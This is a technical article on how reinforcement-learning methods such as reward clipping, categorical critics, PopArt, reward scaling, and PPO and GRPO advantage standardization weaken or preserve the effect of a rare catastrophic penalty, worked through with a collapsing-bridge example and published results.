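Exponentially spaced bins offer fine resolution near zero and a huge range. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, use them in DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its actor and critic on imagined experience. The bins and the value are

$$B = \text{symexp}([-20, \dots, +20]), \qquad v = \text{softmax}(f(x))^\top B.$$

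The outermost bins lie at about ±485 million, so −10,000 is well inside the range. The critic averages the bins' positions in original units, so the value of crossing is −9.001 and the effective penalty is the full 10,000. If it instead averaged the exponents from −20 to 20 and then applied symexp, it could give crossing a value of about 0.98, as the plain symlog critic does.

The size of the penalty also has no effect on the size of the gradient. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to each of the network's raw outputs is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it always lies between −1 and 1. For example, a tabular critic might have two bins, at 1 and −10,000, and a learning rate of 0.01. If it starts at the correct probabilities, one collapse raises the probability of the lower bin from 0.00100 to about 0.00102, which lowers the value from −9.0 to −9.2. With a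 squared-error loss and the same learning rate, the value would fall from −9 to about −109.

This makes learning steadier but gives the agent no more information about the risk. The agent still has to learn from experience that collapses make up 0.1% of crossings, and the critic's estimate is sensitive to small errors in that probability. If the critic gives the lower bin a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.001, the estimated value of crossing rises to about 0, and at 0.00004 the agent crosses.

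The value is even more sensitive to the far bins, and a probability of one in a billion on the outermost negative bin lowers it by 0.49. Hafner and colleagues found that randomly initialized networks could predict large rewards at the start of training and delay learning. They therefore initialized the output weights to zero, so that matching positive and negative bins start with equal probability and the initial value is zero.

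#### The rest of the agent

DreamerV3's critic learns partly from rewards that the world model predicts, so the reward predictor must also preserve the mean. One passage in the paper gives the predictor a squared loss on symlog values, and a later one gives it the two-hot loss. The difference matters if the model's internal state doesn't show whether the bridge has collapsed. The squared loss would then reduce the penalty to about 19 before the critic learned from it, while the two-hot loss would preserve the mean. If the state does show a collapse, it corresponds to only one reward, and either loss can recover −10,000.

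The actor also divides advantages by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, or by 1 if that range is less than 1. When collapses make up 0.1% of returns, both percentiles lie among ordinary returns, so the actor divides by 1. If collapses made up more than 5% of returns, as they might early in training on a dangerous task, the range would be about 10,000. The difference of 0.5 between a successful crossing and the detour would shrink to 0.00005, a sixth of the weight on the actor's bonus for random behaviour. The agent would still learn to avoid collapses, but for a while training would barely favour better safe actions over worse ones.

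#### Evidence on categorical critics

DreamerV3 used one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks and beat specialized algorithms on a wide range of benchmarks. Hafner and colleagues removed its components one at a time on 14 tasks. The two-hot loss helped on average, though less than the world model's main training objective, and individual techniques mattered only on some tasks. On a benchmark of small diagnostic problems, DreamerV3 improved on earlier algorithms, especially in robustness to reward scale. This result is encouraging for a designer with a large $M$, but a task whose rewards are all large is easier than one with a single large loss in a thousand episodes.

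Nauman and colleagues used two other categorical critics, SimbaV2 and BRC, which also normalize rewards. SimbaV2 comes from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Training it on varied versions of each task's reward improved its final performance on the original reward by around 10% across 23 control tasks. An agent with a conventional critic, which outputs a single number, gained about as much on nine image-based tasks, so a categorical critic wasn't necessary to handle these moderate changes in reward scale.

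#### Quantile critics

Some critics predict quantiles of the return instead of probabilities for fixed bins. Their range has no preset limit, but they can miss a rare loss. Suppose a critic averages 200 quantiles, at levels of 0.25%, 0.75% and so on up to 99.75%. Collapses make up only the lowest 0.1% of returns, so all 200 quantiles equal 1, and the estimated value of crossing is also 1. With 600 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.083% and that quantile equals −10,000. It has a weight of 1/600 in the average, but collapses make up only 1/1,000 of returns, so the critic overstates the risk and the effective penalty is about 16,700. Patterson and colleagues observe more generally that distributional methods that learn robust statistics no longer target the expected return.

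### Clipping with a growing limit

Ordinary temporal-difference learning can fail without clipping, so the results above do not mean that a critic should never clip large errors. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) demonstrates this failure for rewards with a finite mean and infinite variance, such as the running time of a search algorithm that occasionally takes extremely long.

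In their first example, a critic with four features estimated values for 64 states, with heavy-tailed noise added to every reward. The errors of ordinary temporal-difference learning did not shrink and sometimes grew, even with a small learning rate and with parameters averaged over time and kept within a fixed radius. A version with clipping converged on the same rewards and settings. The pattern was the same in two larger examples with 256 states.

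Their version sets a limit $b_t$ on the length of the update vector at step $t$, and the limit grows during training. An update longer than $b_t$ is skipped entirely, rather than shortened. Early outliers then can't wreck the estimate, and the error from skipping fades as the limit rises. To state the guarantee, let $\nu$ be a number between 0 and 1 that describes the tail of the rewards, with smaller values for heavier tails. The conditions are as follows:

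- The average of $|r|^{1+\nu}$ is finite and bounded in every state, for some $\nu$ above 0 and at most 1.
- The mean reward in every state lies between −1 and 1.
- The policy is fixed, and the states it visits settle quickly into a stable long-run distribution.
- The critic is linear in its features, and some parameters within the chosen radius represent the true values exactly. If none do, an approximation error remains.

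The first schedule uses $b_t = (ut)^{1/(1+\nu)}$, where $u$ bounds the average of the update length raised to the power $1+\nu$. For independent samples, the expected squared error after $T$ steps shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-\nu/(1+\nu)}$. If no feature is redundant, the simpler schedule $b_t = t$, with a learning rate proportional to $1/t$, improves the rate to about $T^{-\nu}$. Cayci and Eryilmaz prove a similar bound for consecutive, correlated samples under the first schedule. They also extend the method to an actor-critic algorithm, where they further assume that the training data sufficiently cover the states and actions the best policy would choose.

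#### The growing limit at the bridge

A penalty of 10,000 has finite variance, so the bridge doesn't need the heavy-tailed theory, but it shows how the schedule works. Dividing all rewards by 10 brings the mean of crossing to −0.9, within the required range, and makes a collapse worth −1,000. With a single value to learn and the schedule $b_t = t$, the learning rate is $1/t$, so the critic keeps a running average. It skips any collapse in roughly the first 1,000 crossings and counts every later one in full. Ignoring the restriction on the parameters' radius, the expected effective penalty after $n$ crossings, for $n$ above 1,000, is about

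$$10{,}000 \times \left(1 - \frac{1{,}000}{n}\right).$$

The limit reaches 5,000 after 2,000 crossings and 9,000 after 10,000. If it stayed at 500, the critic would skip every collapse and value crossing at 1, as though collapses gave the same reward as successes.

The guarantee depends on the learning rate as much as on the limit. In both schedules, the learning rate is small enough that even the largest permitted update moves the parameters by no more than a fixed amount. A neural critic with a constant learning rate would not have this bound, because the limit would eventually grow large enough to leave an error of 10,000 unreduced.

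## PopArt and running normalization

A squared-error critic keeps the full penalty but has to train on errors of 10,000. Measuring the targets in larger units makes those errors smaller without changing what the critic estimates. To use a fixed divisor, the designer would have to know the right one in advance, and the size of the returns changes as the agent improves. Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt ("Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets") as a replacement for clipping in DQN. It learns the divisor from the targets during training.

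### How PopArt works

The network produces a normalized estimate $g$, and the critic converts it to ordinary units with a scale $\sigma$ and a shift $\mu$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sigma\,g(s,a) + \mu, \qquad g(s,a) = W h_\theta(s,a) + b$$

As before, $h_\theta$ denotes the features from the lower layers, and $W$ and $b$ are the parameters of the last layer. The algorithm takes four steps for each new target $y$.

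1. It updates running averages of the target and of its square, with a step size $\beta$, and computes the new scale from them:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta y^2, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\nu - \mu^2}$$

2. It changes the last layer to compensate for the new scale and shift:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,W, \qquad b \leftarrow \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}\,b + \mu_{\text{old}} - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

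3. It normalizes the target to $\tilde y = (y-\mu)/\sigma$.
4. It takes an ordinary gradient step on the squared error between $g$ and $\tilde y$.

Substituting the new $W$ and $b$ into the formula for $Q$ gives the old value for every input, so the second step alone never changes an estimate.

The order of the steps limits how large a normalized target can be. Let $d = y - \mu_{\text{old}}$ be the distance from the new target to the old average. After the first step, the remaining distance is $(1-\beta)d$, and the new variance is $(1-\beta)\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \beta(1-\beta)d^2$. Leaving out the old variance can only make the ratio larger, so

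$$|\tilde y| = \frac{(1-\beta)|d|}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \beta(1-\beta)d^2}} \le \sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}}.$$

This is Proposition 2 of the PopArt paper. It holds for any distribution of targets. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the value used in the Atari experiments, no normalized target can exceed 100 in magnitude, whether $M$ is 10,000 or 10 billion.

The bound is fixed only if $\beta$ is constant. A plain average over all data has $\beta = 1/t$, so the bound grows as $\sqrt{t-1}$. After a million targets, a first collapse could therefore have a normalized target of about −1,000.

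### One collapse, step by step

Suppose the bridge first collapses after the agent has crossed it and taken the detour equally often. The targets before the collapse were 1 and 0.5, so $\mu = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, and the critic had fitted both actions.

| | Before the collapse | After steps 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift $\mu$ | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Scale $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 100 |
| Normalized estimate for crossing | 1 | 0.0125 |
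| Normalized estimate for the detour | −1 | 0.0075 |
| Estimate for crossing in ordinary units | 1 | 1 |
| Estimate for the detour in ordinary units | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Normalized value of −10,000 | −40,003 | −99.99 |

With the new scale, the gradient step uses a target of −100 instead of about −40,000.

Without the compensation in step 2, the normalized estimates would stay at 1 and −1 while the scale grew 400-fold. The critic would then value crossing at about +100 and the detour at about −100, so the collapse would make the bridge look far better. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) describes a simpler normalization that standardizes the value targets and converts the outputs back without this compensation.

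PopArt's protection makes ordinary returns harder to tell apart. The difference between a successful crossing and the detour falls from 2 normalized units before the collapse to 0.005 afterwards. The variance then shrinks by a factor of $1-\beta$ with each update, so the scale takes $\ln 4/0.0001 \approx 14{,}000$ updates to halve. At the bridge, an agent that crosses half the time encounters a collapse about once in 2,000 targets, so the scale doesn't have time to halve and settles around 224.

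Van Hasselt and colleagues also consider setting the scale from percentiles of the targets. If the scale covers the middle 99% of targets, collapses fall outside that range and the scale stays at 0.25. Ordinary differences stay visible, but a collapse again becomes a normalized target of about −40,000. The scale can also cover the full range from smallest to largest target, which they expect to be safe but slow. Every target then fits between −1 and 1, but the difference between crossing and detour shrinks to 0.0001.

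### A regression test with a rare target

Van Hasselt and colleagues first tested PopArt on a supervised problem with a rare outlier. A small network received the binary digits of a random integer between 0 and 1,023 and had to output the integer. Once in every 1,000 samples, all 16 input digits were 1 and the target was 65,535. They compared plain gradient descent, rescaling without output preservation, and full PopArt. They chose the best step sizes for each method from a grid and repeated each run 50 times.

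| Method | Best learning rate | Best $\beta$ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient descent | $10^{-3.5}$ | none | error almost flat between outliers |
| Rescaling only | $10^{-2.5}$ | $10^{-4}$ | faster learning, high error after each outlier |
| PopArt | $10^{-2.5}$ | $10^{-0.5}$ | much lower error than either |

Plain gradient descent needed a small learning rate to stay stable when outliers appeared, so it learned the ordinary numbers too slowly. Rescaling alone allowed a learning rate ten times as high, but each change of scale disrupted the outputs for ordinary inputs. PopArt avoided both problems and worked best with a $\beta$ of about 0.32, which updates the scale very quickly. At that setting, a normalized target can't exceed 1.5, and the scale halves within four samples.

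The outlier is as rare as a collapse at the bridge, but it is much easier to learn. Its input is unique, so the network can give it a separate output. A collapse has the same input as the 999 successful crossings, so the critic has to average the outcomes. The experiment is good evidence that PopArt protects ordinary predictions from a rare, huge target, but it did not test whether PopArt gives the right weight to a rare loss that the critic can't predict from its input.

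### Does PopArt erase severity?

Like reward clipping, PopArt maps every sufficiently large penalty to about the same value, −100, but it keeps the scale in $\sigma$. A collapse with $M = 10{,}000$ raises $\sigma$ to 100, and one with $M = 1{,}000{,}000$ raises it to 10,000. Multiplying the normalized penalty by $\sigma$ recovers the difference between the two.

For a fixed scale and shift, the squared loss is smallest when the normalized estimate equals the average normalized target:

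$$g^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[y]-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad Q^* = \sigma g^* + \mu = \mathbb{E}[y]$$

That is −9.001 at the bridge, with the full effective penalty of 10,000. Dividing all values by the same positive number and shifting them by the same amount also doesn't change which action ranks highest.

The scale changes during training, but another of the paper's propositions shows that, under plain gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to an unnormalized critic with the updates to its lower layers divided by $\sigma^2$ and the updates to its last layer unchanged. A table of values has no lower layers, so PopArt has no effect on it. At a learning rate of 0.01, a collapse still moves the estimated value of crossing from 1 to −99. The sampling noise also remains, and a precise estimate still needs 100,000 crossings.

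PopArt fixes the damage to the lower layers. In the two-weight network described earlier, one collapse at a learning rate of 0.001 raised the estimate for crossing from 1 to 58.5. With the lower weight's update divided by PopArt's $\sigma^2$ of 10,000, the same collapse lowers the estimates to −1.5 for crossing and −0.75 for the detour. The detour's estimate still falls when it shouldn't, because the two actions share weights, but crossing now ranks below the detour.

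PopArt preserves severity except where it caps individual samples or where components work in normalized units.

#### The cap on a single sample

If collapses are so rare that the scale falls back to 0.25 between them, they have little influence on the lower layers. The error of 10,000 is divided by a $\sigma^2$ of 10,000, which gives 1, the same as an ordinary error of 0.0625 divided by a $\sigma^2$ of 0.0625 just before the collapse. The last layer still receives the full error, so it can learn the correct value if the existing features separate dangerous actions from safe ones. If they don't, the collapse does little to improve them.

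The cap is more serious in an actor-critic method that also normalizes the policy's updates, because those updates are never converted back to ordinary units. With the scale at 0.25, a collapse capped at −100 pushes the policy only as hard as a loss of 25 would have at the earlier scale. Raising $M$ doesn't help. The effect is small at the original bridge, where the scale stays near 224, but large when collapses are much further apart than $1/\beta$ updates.

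Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, extended the method to actor-critic agents and used the opposite order, taking the gradient step before updating the statistics. Proposition 2 therefore doesn't cover the first outlier, which is normalized with the old statistics and is still enormous when it reaches the policy and critic. The outlier keeps its full weight in that update, but the agent loses the protection against it. Hessel and colleagues note that updating the statistics first would rescale sooner but wasn't necessary in their experiments.

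They also averaged the targets within each 100-step rollout before updating the statistics. If each step were a bridge episode, one collapse would count in the statistics as about −100 instead of −10,000, and the scale would settle around 22 instead of 224. Later collapses would then have normalized targets of about −450, outside the bound of 58 that their $\beta$ of 0.0003 would give without the averaging.

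#### Error clipping and limits on the scale

Adding a Huber loss with a threshold of 1 to a PopArt critic limits each error to one standard deviation. At a scale of 224, the limit is 224 reward units and the effective penalty is about 223, so the agent crosses. As it crosses more often, the scale rises to 316 and the effective penalty to about 315, which is still below 499. Van Hasselt and colleagues turned off error clipping in their PopArt agent, so their Atari results don't involve this problem.

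Limits on the scale do less direct harm. Hessel and colleagues kept $\sigma$ between 0.0001 and 1,000,000. The upper limit has no effect at $M = 10{,}000$, but for a penalty in the billions it would stop the scale from growing, and the normalized errors would again become very large. The target would still contain all of $M$, but a limit on the gradient norm might then remove much of its effect.

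The lower limit on the scale can matter even for a modest penalty. If an agent has only ever crossed successfully, all its targets are 1 and the scale falls to the limit of 0.0001. If the gradient step comes before the statistics update, a collapse would then produce a normalized target of about −100 million.

#### A fixed entropy bonus

If the advantages shrink by a factor of 224 and the weight on the bonus for randomness, or entropy, stays the same, the bonus becomes 224 times as important. With a weight of 0.01, it acts like a weight of 2.24 in reward units. The policy that maximizes the sum then crosses with probability

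$$\frac{1}{1+e^{9.501/2.24}} \approx 1.4\%,$$

although crossing is much the worse action. It would also choose the better of two safe actions only 56% of the time if they differed by 0.5. Hessel and colleagues adjusted the weight automatically during training, which can reduce this problem.

#### Equal weight for every task

Hessel and colleagues wanted a single network to play many games without neglecting those with small scores. They gave every game its own scale and shift, so that each had a similar influence on learning. The results were striking. A single agent trained on 57 Atari games reached these median scores, where random play counts as 0% and a human player as 100%:

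| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IMPALA, the original agent | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% |

On 30 tasks in a three-dimensional environment, PopArt raised the average score from 60.6% to 73.5%. On Atari, a control agent with a separate value output for each game but no normalization did slightly worse than the original agent, so the extra outputs don't explain the gain.

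Equal influence is a sensible goal for games, but not when only one task contains a catastrophe. Suppose the same policy learns the bridge and a harmless game in which good and bad play differ by 1 point and the normalization scale is 1. In ordinary units, the choice at the bridge matters 9.5 times as much as the choice in the game. In normalized units, the difference at the bridge is $9.5/224 = 0.042$, so the game matters 24 times as much. Normalization preserves the ranking of actions within each task, but it favours the game when the two tasks compete for the network's capacity.

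### Scaling rewards and then clipping them

PPO implementations often normalize the rewards instead of the critic's targets. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) gives the usual procedure. It keeps a running discounted sum of past rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad r_t^{\text{scaled}} = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

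Many versions then clip the result. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) clips it to between −10 and 10. The `VecNormalize` wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 also clips normalized rewards, and the user can set the limit through `clip_reward`.

Division alone would preserve severity once the standard deviation had settled. The clip is what removes part of the penalty. If the agent always crosses, the standard deviation of its rewards is 316, so a collapse is scaled to −31.6 and then clipped to −10. Converted back to ordinary units, that is

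$$M_{\text{eff}} = 10 \times 316.1 = 3{,}161.$$

The agent still takes the detour. If it crosses only half the time, the standard deviation falls to 224 and the effective penalty is 2,236, which is also large enough to make the agent take the detour.

#### Why rarer catastrophes lose more

A large, rare penalty supplies nearly all the variance of the rewards, so it largely determines the unit in which the clip measures it. That unit is about $M\sqrt{p}$, and the penalty therefore lies about

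$$\frac{M}{M\sqrt{p}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}$$

standard deviations from ordinary rewards. A rarer penalty adds less to the standard deviation and so lies more standard deviations out. A clip at 10 keeps the share $10\sqrt{p}$ of the penalty, or all of it when $p$ is above about 1 in 100:

$$M_{\text{eff}} \approx 10\,M\sqrt{p}$$

Unlike clipping raw rewards, this leaves an effective penalty that still grows in proportion to $M$. A designer can compensate by choosing a larger number, but the number has to grow faster than the catastrophe becomes rare:

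| Collapse probability | Share of $M$ kept | Threshold for $M$ without clipping | Threshold with a clip at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 499 | about 1,580 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 4,999 | about 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 499,999 | about 50 million |

With $M = 10{,}000$ and a collapse once in 10,000 crossings, the agent should take the detour. But the effective penalty is only about 1,000, so the agent crosses.

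Here $p$ is the share of all rewards that are catastrophes, not the risk per crossing. Suppose the crossing is the last step of a 100-step episode and the other 99 steps give zero reward. Collapses make up one reward in 100,000, clipping leaves 3.2% of the penalty, and the effective penalty at the original bridge is about 316. The agent crosses, even though the bridge and $M$ are unchanged.

How much of the penalty remains after clipping also depends on whether the catastrophe ends the episode. Stable Baselines, the predecessor of the current library, resets the running sum at the end of each episode (*Source code for stable_baselines.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*), so a penalty that ends the episode enters the sum only once. If the episode continues, the penalty stays in the sum and shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this raises the standard deviation by a factor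 of $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2} \approx 7$, so about seven times as much of the penalty remains after clipping, up to the full amount.

#### A critic in outdated units

Reward scaling has no counterpart to PopArt's compensating step. Before any collapse, the rewards of an agent that uses both routes equally have a standard deviation of 0.25, and its critic learns to value crossing at 4 scaled units and the detour at 2. If the first collapse is the thousandth reward, and the statistics weight all rewards equally, the standard deviation jumps to 316. The critic's estimates of 4 and 2 now correspond to 1,265 and 632 in ordinary units, and it has to relearn both.

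A constant divisor avoids both the jump and the dependence on $p$, and it may work just as well. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking tasks, and that scaling by a constant worked as well as running scaling. It proposes that scaling helps because it brings rewards into the same range as the critic's initial estimates. In language-model training, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reported similar training curves with and without running reward scaling. Neither experiment included a catastrophe penalty, but the results suggest that a designer who has one may lose little by using a constant.

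Gymnasium's `NormalizeReward` wrapper rescales rewards with running statistics. The user can freeze these statistics, after which the divisor stays constant.

### Return-based Scaling

Schaul and colleagues proposed rescaling the critic's errors, so that the values themselves stay in ordinary units. Their method divides each temporal-difference error by a scale computed from rewards, returns and discounts:

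$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G^2]$$

The discount factor has a variance here because it is counted as zero on the last step of an episode. The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training. It was chosen over measuring the errors directly because errors shrink as the critic improves, and dividing by ever smaller errors amplifies the remaining noise.

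Unlike PopArt, the method uses statistics from all the data so far, has no settings to tune and doesn't rewrite the last layer. In the bridge example, every step ends an episode, so the second term is zero and $\sigma$ is 316 for an agent that always crosses. Dividing all errors by 316 doesn't change the average that a squared-error critic learns, so its estimate still includes the full penalty.

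The exception is a safeguard for the first very large reward. Schaul and colleagues stress that such a reward must enter the statistics before the critic learns from it, which is hard to guarantee in a distributed system. They therefore divide by the largest of three numbers: $\sigma$, the same quantity computed from the current batch alone, and the noise level of the untrained critic. They expected the batch term to have no effect most of the time, because it usually underestimates the scale.

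When the penalty is rare, the opposite of that expectation holds. In a batch of 32 crossings with one collapse, the batch term is about 1,740, more than five times the long-run scale. The safeguard therefore applies to every collapse, not only the first. With a batch of $B$ rewards, it keeps roughly a fraction $\sqrt{Bp}$ of the penalty, by the same reasoning as for the clip at 10. At the bridge, the effective penalty is about 1,850, which passes. Their agent trained on batches of longer sequences, which would keep more of the penalty. If a collapse happened once in a million crossings, a batch of 32 would keep only about 0.6%.

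Schaul and colleagues compared Return-based Scaling with PopArt on the Atari game Asterix, which gives a reward of −1,000,000 when the score counter resets. In the agent with ten value outputs, PopArt's scale made large jumps and the score repeatedly collapsed. With Return-based Scaling, the size of the losses and the learning both stayed stable, even though the score varied enormously. Schaul and colleagues attribute the difference to PopArt's shorter memory, which fits the bridge calculation, where one collapse multiplies the scale by 400.

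Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing a rare, huge penalty, but it covers only one game, and stable learning doesn't show that the agent learned how bad the reset was. Schaul and colleagues note that the ideal policy stops collecting points just before the counter resets, but they don't report whether either agent learned to do so. Across all 57 games, PopArt did almost as well as their method overall, though its median score was far lower.

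### PopArt at three reward scales

More recently, Luo (2026) tested PopArt on rewards multiplied by a constant. *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience* is mainly about a learning rule that another algorithm discovered, but it also compares A2C, a standard actor-critic method, with and without PopArt. The agent played Catch, a small game in which it moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. Luo ran each version 12 times at each reward scale. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play.

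| All rewards multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

PopArt turned complete failure into near-perfect play at the largest reward scale but made no difference at the smallest. Luo does not isolate the reason. One possible reason is the fixed entropy bonus, whose weight of 0.01 was ten times the size of the rewards at the smallest scale. The bonus would still dominate the policy update if this version of PopArt normalized the critic's targets but not the policy's advantages.

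Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves severity unchanged because all the targets grow by the same factor. The running scale soon adjusts to the new size and stays there. At the bridge, 999 targets in 1,000 are ordinary and the other is 10,000 times as large, so the scale has to fit two very different sizes. The result at 1,000 is good evidence that PopArt handles rewards that are large throughout a task, but it doesn't test whether PopArt handles a rare large one.

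## Standardized advantages in PPO and language-model training

PopArt converts the critic's normalized estimates back to ordinary units, so they still include the full penalty. Policy-gradient code often also normalizes the advantages just before updating the policy, and it never converts those back.

### Standardizing over a batch

The usual procedure in PPO takes a batch of advantages, subtracts their mean $\bar A$ and divides by their standard deviation $s_A$:

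$$\tilde A_i = \frac{A_i - \bar A}{s_A}$$

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes standardizing advantages as a common trick, typically applied across an entire batch. This preserves relative severity within a batch, because every advantage is divided by the same number. But a batch with a collapse has a far larger standard deviation than a batch without one, so its update shrinks far more.

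With batches of 100 bridge episodes, half of them crossings, the updates are:

| Batch | Share of batches | Standard deviation | Update before standardizing | Update after standardizing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No collapse | 95% | 0.25 | +0.125 | +0.5 |
| One collapse | 5% | 995 | −50 | −0.05 |

The average standardized update is about +0.47, so the policy learns to cross. In the units of an ordinary batch, the effective penalty is below 30. Raising $M$ doesn't help, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to it. With standardization, the policy drifts towards a crossing rate of 100%, compared with 90% under gradient-norm clipping at 0.5. At a crossing rate of 50%, a batch needs nearly 8,000 episodes before the average update discourages crossing.

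A better critic would not change these numbers, because it would give every bridge episode the same baseline, and subtracting the batch mean would remove that baseline.

### Standardizing over a group

Language-model training often uses a method without a critic, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and a checker or a reward model scores each answer. GRPO then standardizes each reward within the group:

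$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage.

Suppose one answer is a catastrophe with reward $-M$ and the other $G-1$ answers have reward 0. The mean is $-M/G$. The catastrophe lies $M(G-1)/G$ below the mean and each other answer lies $M/G$ above it, so the variance is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{M^2(G-1)^2}{G^2} + (G-1)\frac{M^2}{G^2}\right] = \frac{M^2(G-1)}{G^2}.$$

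The standard deviation is therefore $M\sqrt{G-1}/G$. Dividing by it cancels $M$:

$$\hat A_{\text{catastrophe}} = -\sqrt{G-1}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{other}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}}$$

In a group of eight, the catastrophe has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. (It is −2.47 in code that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, standardizing keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

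#### What happens to the other answers

The other answers rarely all have the same reward. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, prove that as one reward becomes more extreme, its advantage still approaches $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$, while the differences between all the other advantages shrink to zero. Take a group with four right answers (reward 1), three wrong answers (reward 0) and one answer with reward $-M$:

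| Penalty $M$ | Advantage of the penalized answer | Of a wrong answer | Of a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | −1.98 | −0.54 | +0.90 |
| 10 | −2.62 | +0.21 | +0.50 |
| 100 | −2.65 | +0.36 | +0.39 |
| 10,000 | −2.65 | +0.3778 | +0.3781 |

Raising $M$ above 10 barely changes the update's effect on the penalized answer, but it reduces how much the model learns about which answers are right. At $M = 10{,}000$, the update reinforces wrong answers almost as strongly as right ones.

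Li and colleagues treat extreme rewards as contamination, such as scoring errors. They pass each reward's distance from a robust centre through a function that levels off at a chosen limit. This restores the contrast between ordinary answers, but if the designer chose the penalty deliberately, the limit works much like reward clipping.

#### Groups at the bridge

If eight bridge episodes form a group and half of all episodes are crossings, a group without a collapse produces an average update of +0.46 towards crossing. A group with one collapse produces about −0.17, roughly a third as large in the opposite direction, and only 0.4% of groups contain a collapse. At this crossing rate, the bridge would have to collapse about once in four crossings before the average update pointed away from crossing, even with an enormous $M$.

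### What groups lose and keep

Suppose a model samples eight answers to each of two prompts. The first prompt asks for a restaurant recommendation, and one answer is rude and receives −10. The second asks about cleaning products, and one answer would lead the user to make a poisonous gas and receives −10,000. The other fourteen answers receive 0. After standardization, each group has one advantage of −2.65 and seven of +0.38, so the training signal against the dangerous answer is no stronger than the signal against the rude one.

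Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive a formula for the update from such a group. They consider rewards of 0 and 1, but standardizing makes the result the same for any two values. If $k$ of the $G$ answers have the higher reward, the update is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average direction that makes the better answers more likely, and $\bar s_-$ is the same for the worse ones. In a group of eight answers, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one bad answer, 0.43 with two and 0.5 with four. The size of the update depends on the number of bad answers but not on their severity.

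GRPO still preserves the order of rewards within a group and some information about frequency, because a catastrophe that occurs in more groups affects more updates. This may be enough when the answer itself determines whether harm occurs and an equally good safe answer exists, since training then only has to rank the harmful answer last. Severity matters when a risky answer usually gets a higher reward, as at the bridge, or when different prompts require conflicting changes to the same parameters.

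Even information about frequency is limited when catastrophes are rare. A group with identical rewards produces no update. Bay and Yearick estimated that 44% of groups of eight would have identical rewards on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, fewer than one group of eight in 1,000 contains a catastrophe.

### A small penalty with a large effect

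Standardizing can also magnify a tiny penalty. If all answers in a group are wrong and their rewards differ only by a small deduction for length, dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages as large as they would be if the deduction were scaled up.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, propose this as the reason why attempts to shorten a model's reasoning often end in collapse, with very short reasoning and many wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with groups of 16. A correct answer earned 1 plus a bonus for brevity with a weight of 0.3. They then varied the weight $\beta$ of a length-dependent penalty on wrong answers. The original model solved 88.8% of the test problems with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 training steps, the results were:

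| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Training collapsed even at $\beta = 0.01$, 30 times weaker than the bonus for correct answers. Lee and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's standardization. They argue that groups with both right and wrong answers steadily push the model towards shorter reasoning, while groups with only wrong answers occasionally produce very large updates. On problems that the model solves 20% of the time, all 16 answers are wrong in about 2.8% of groups.

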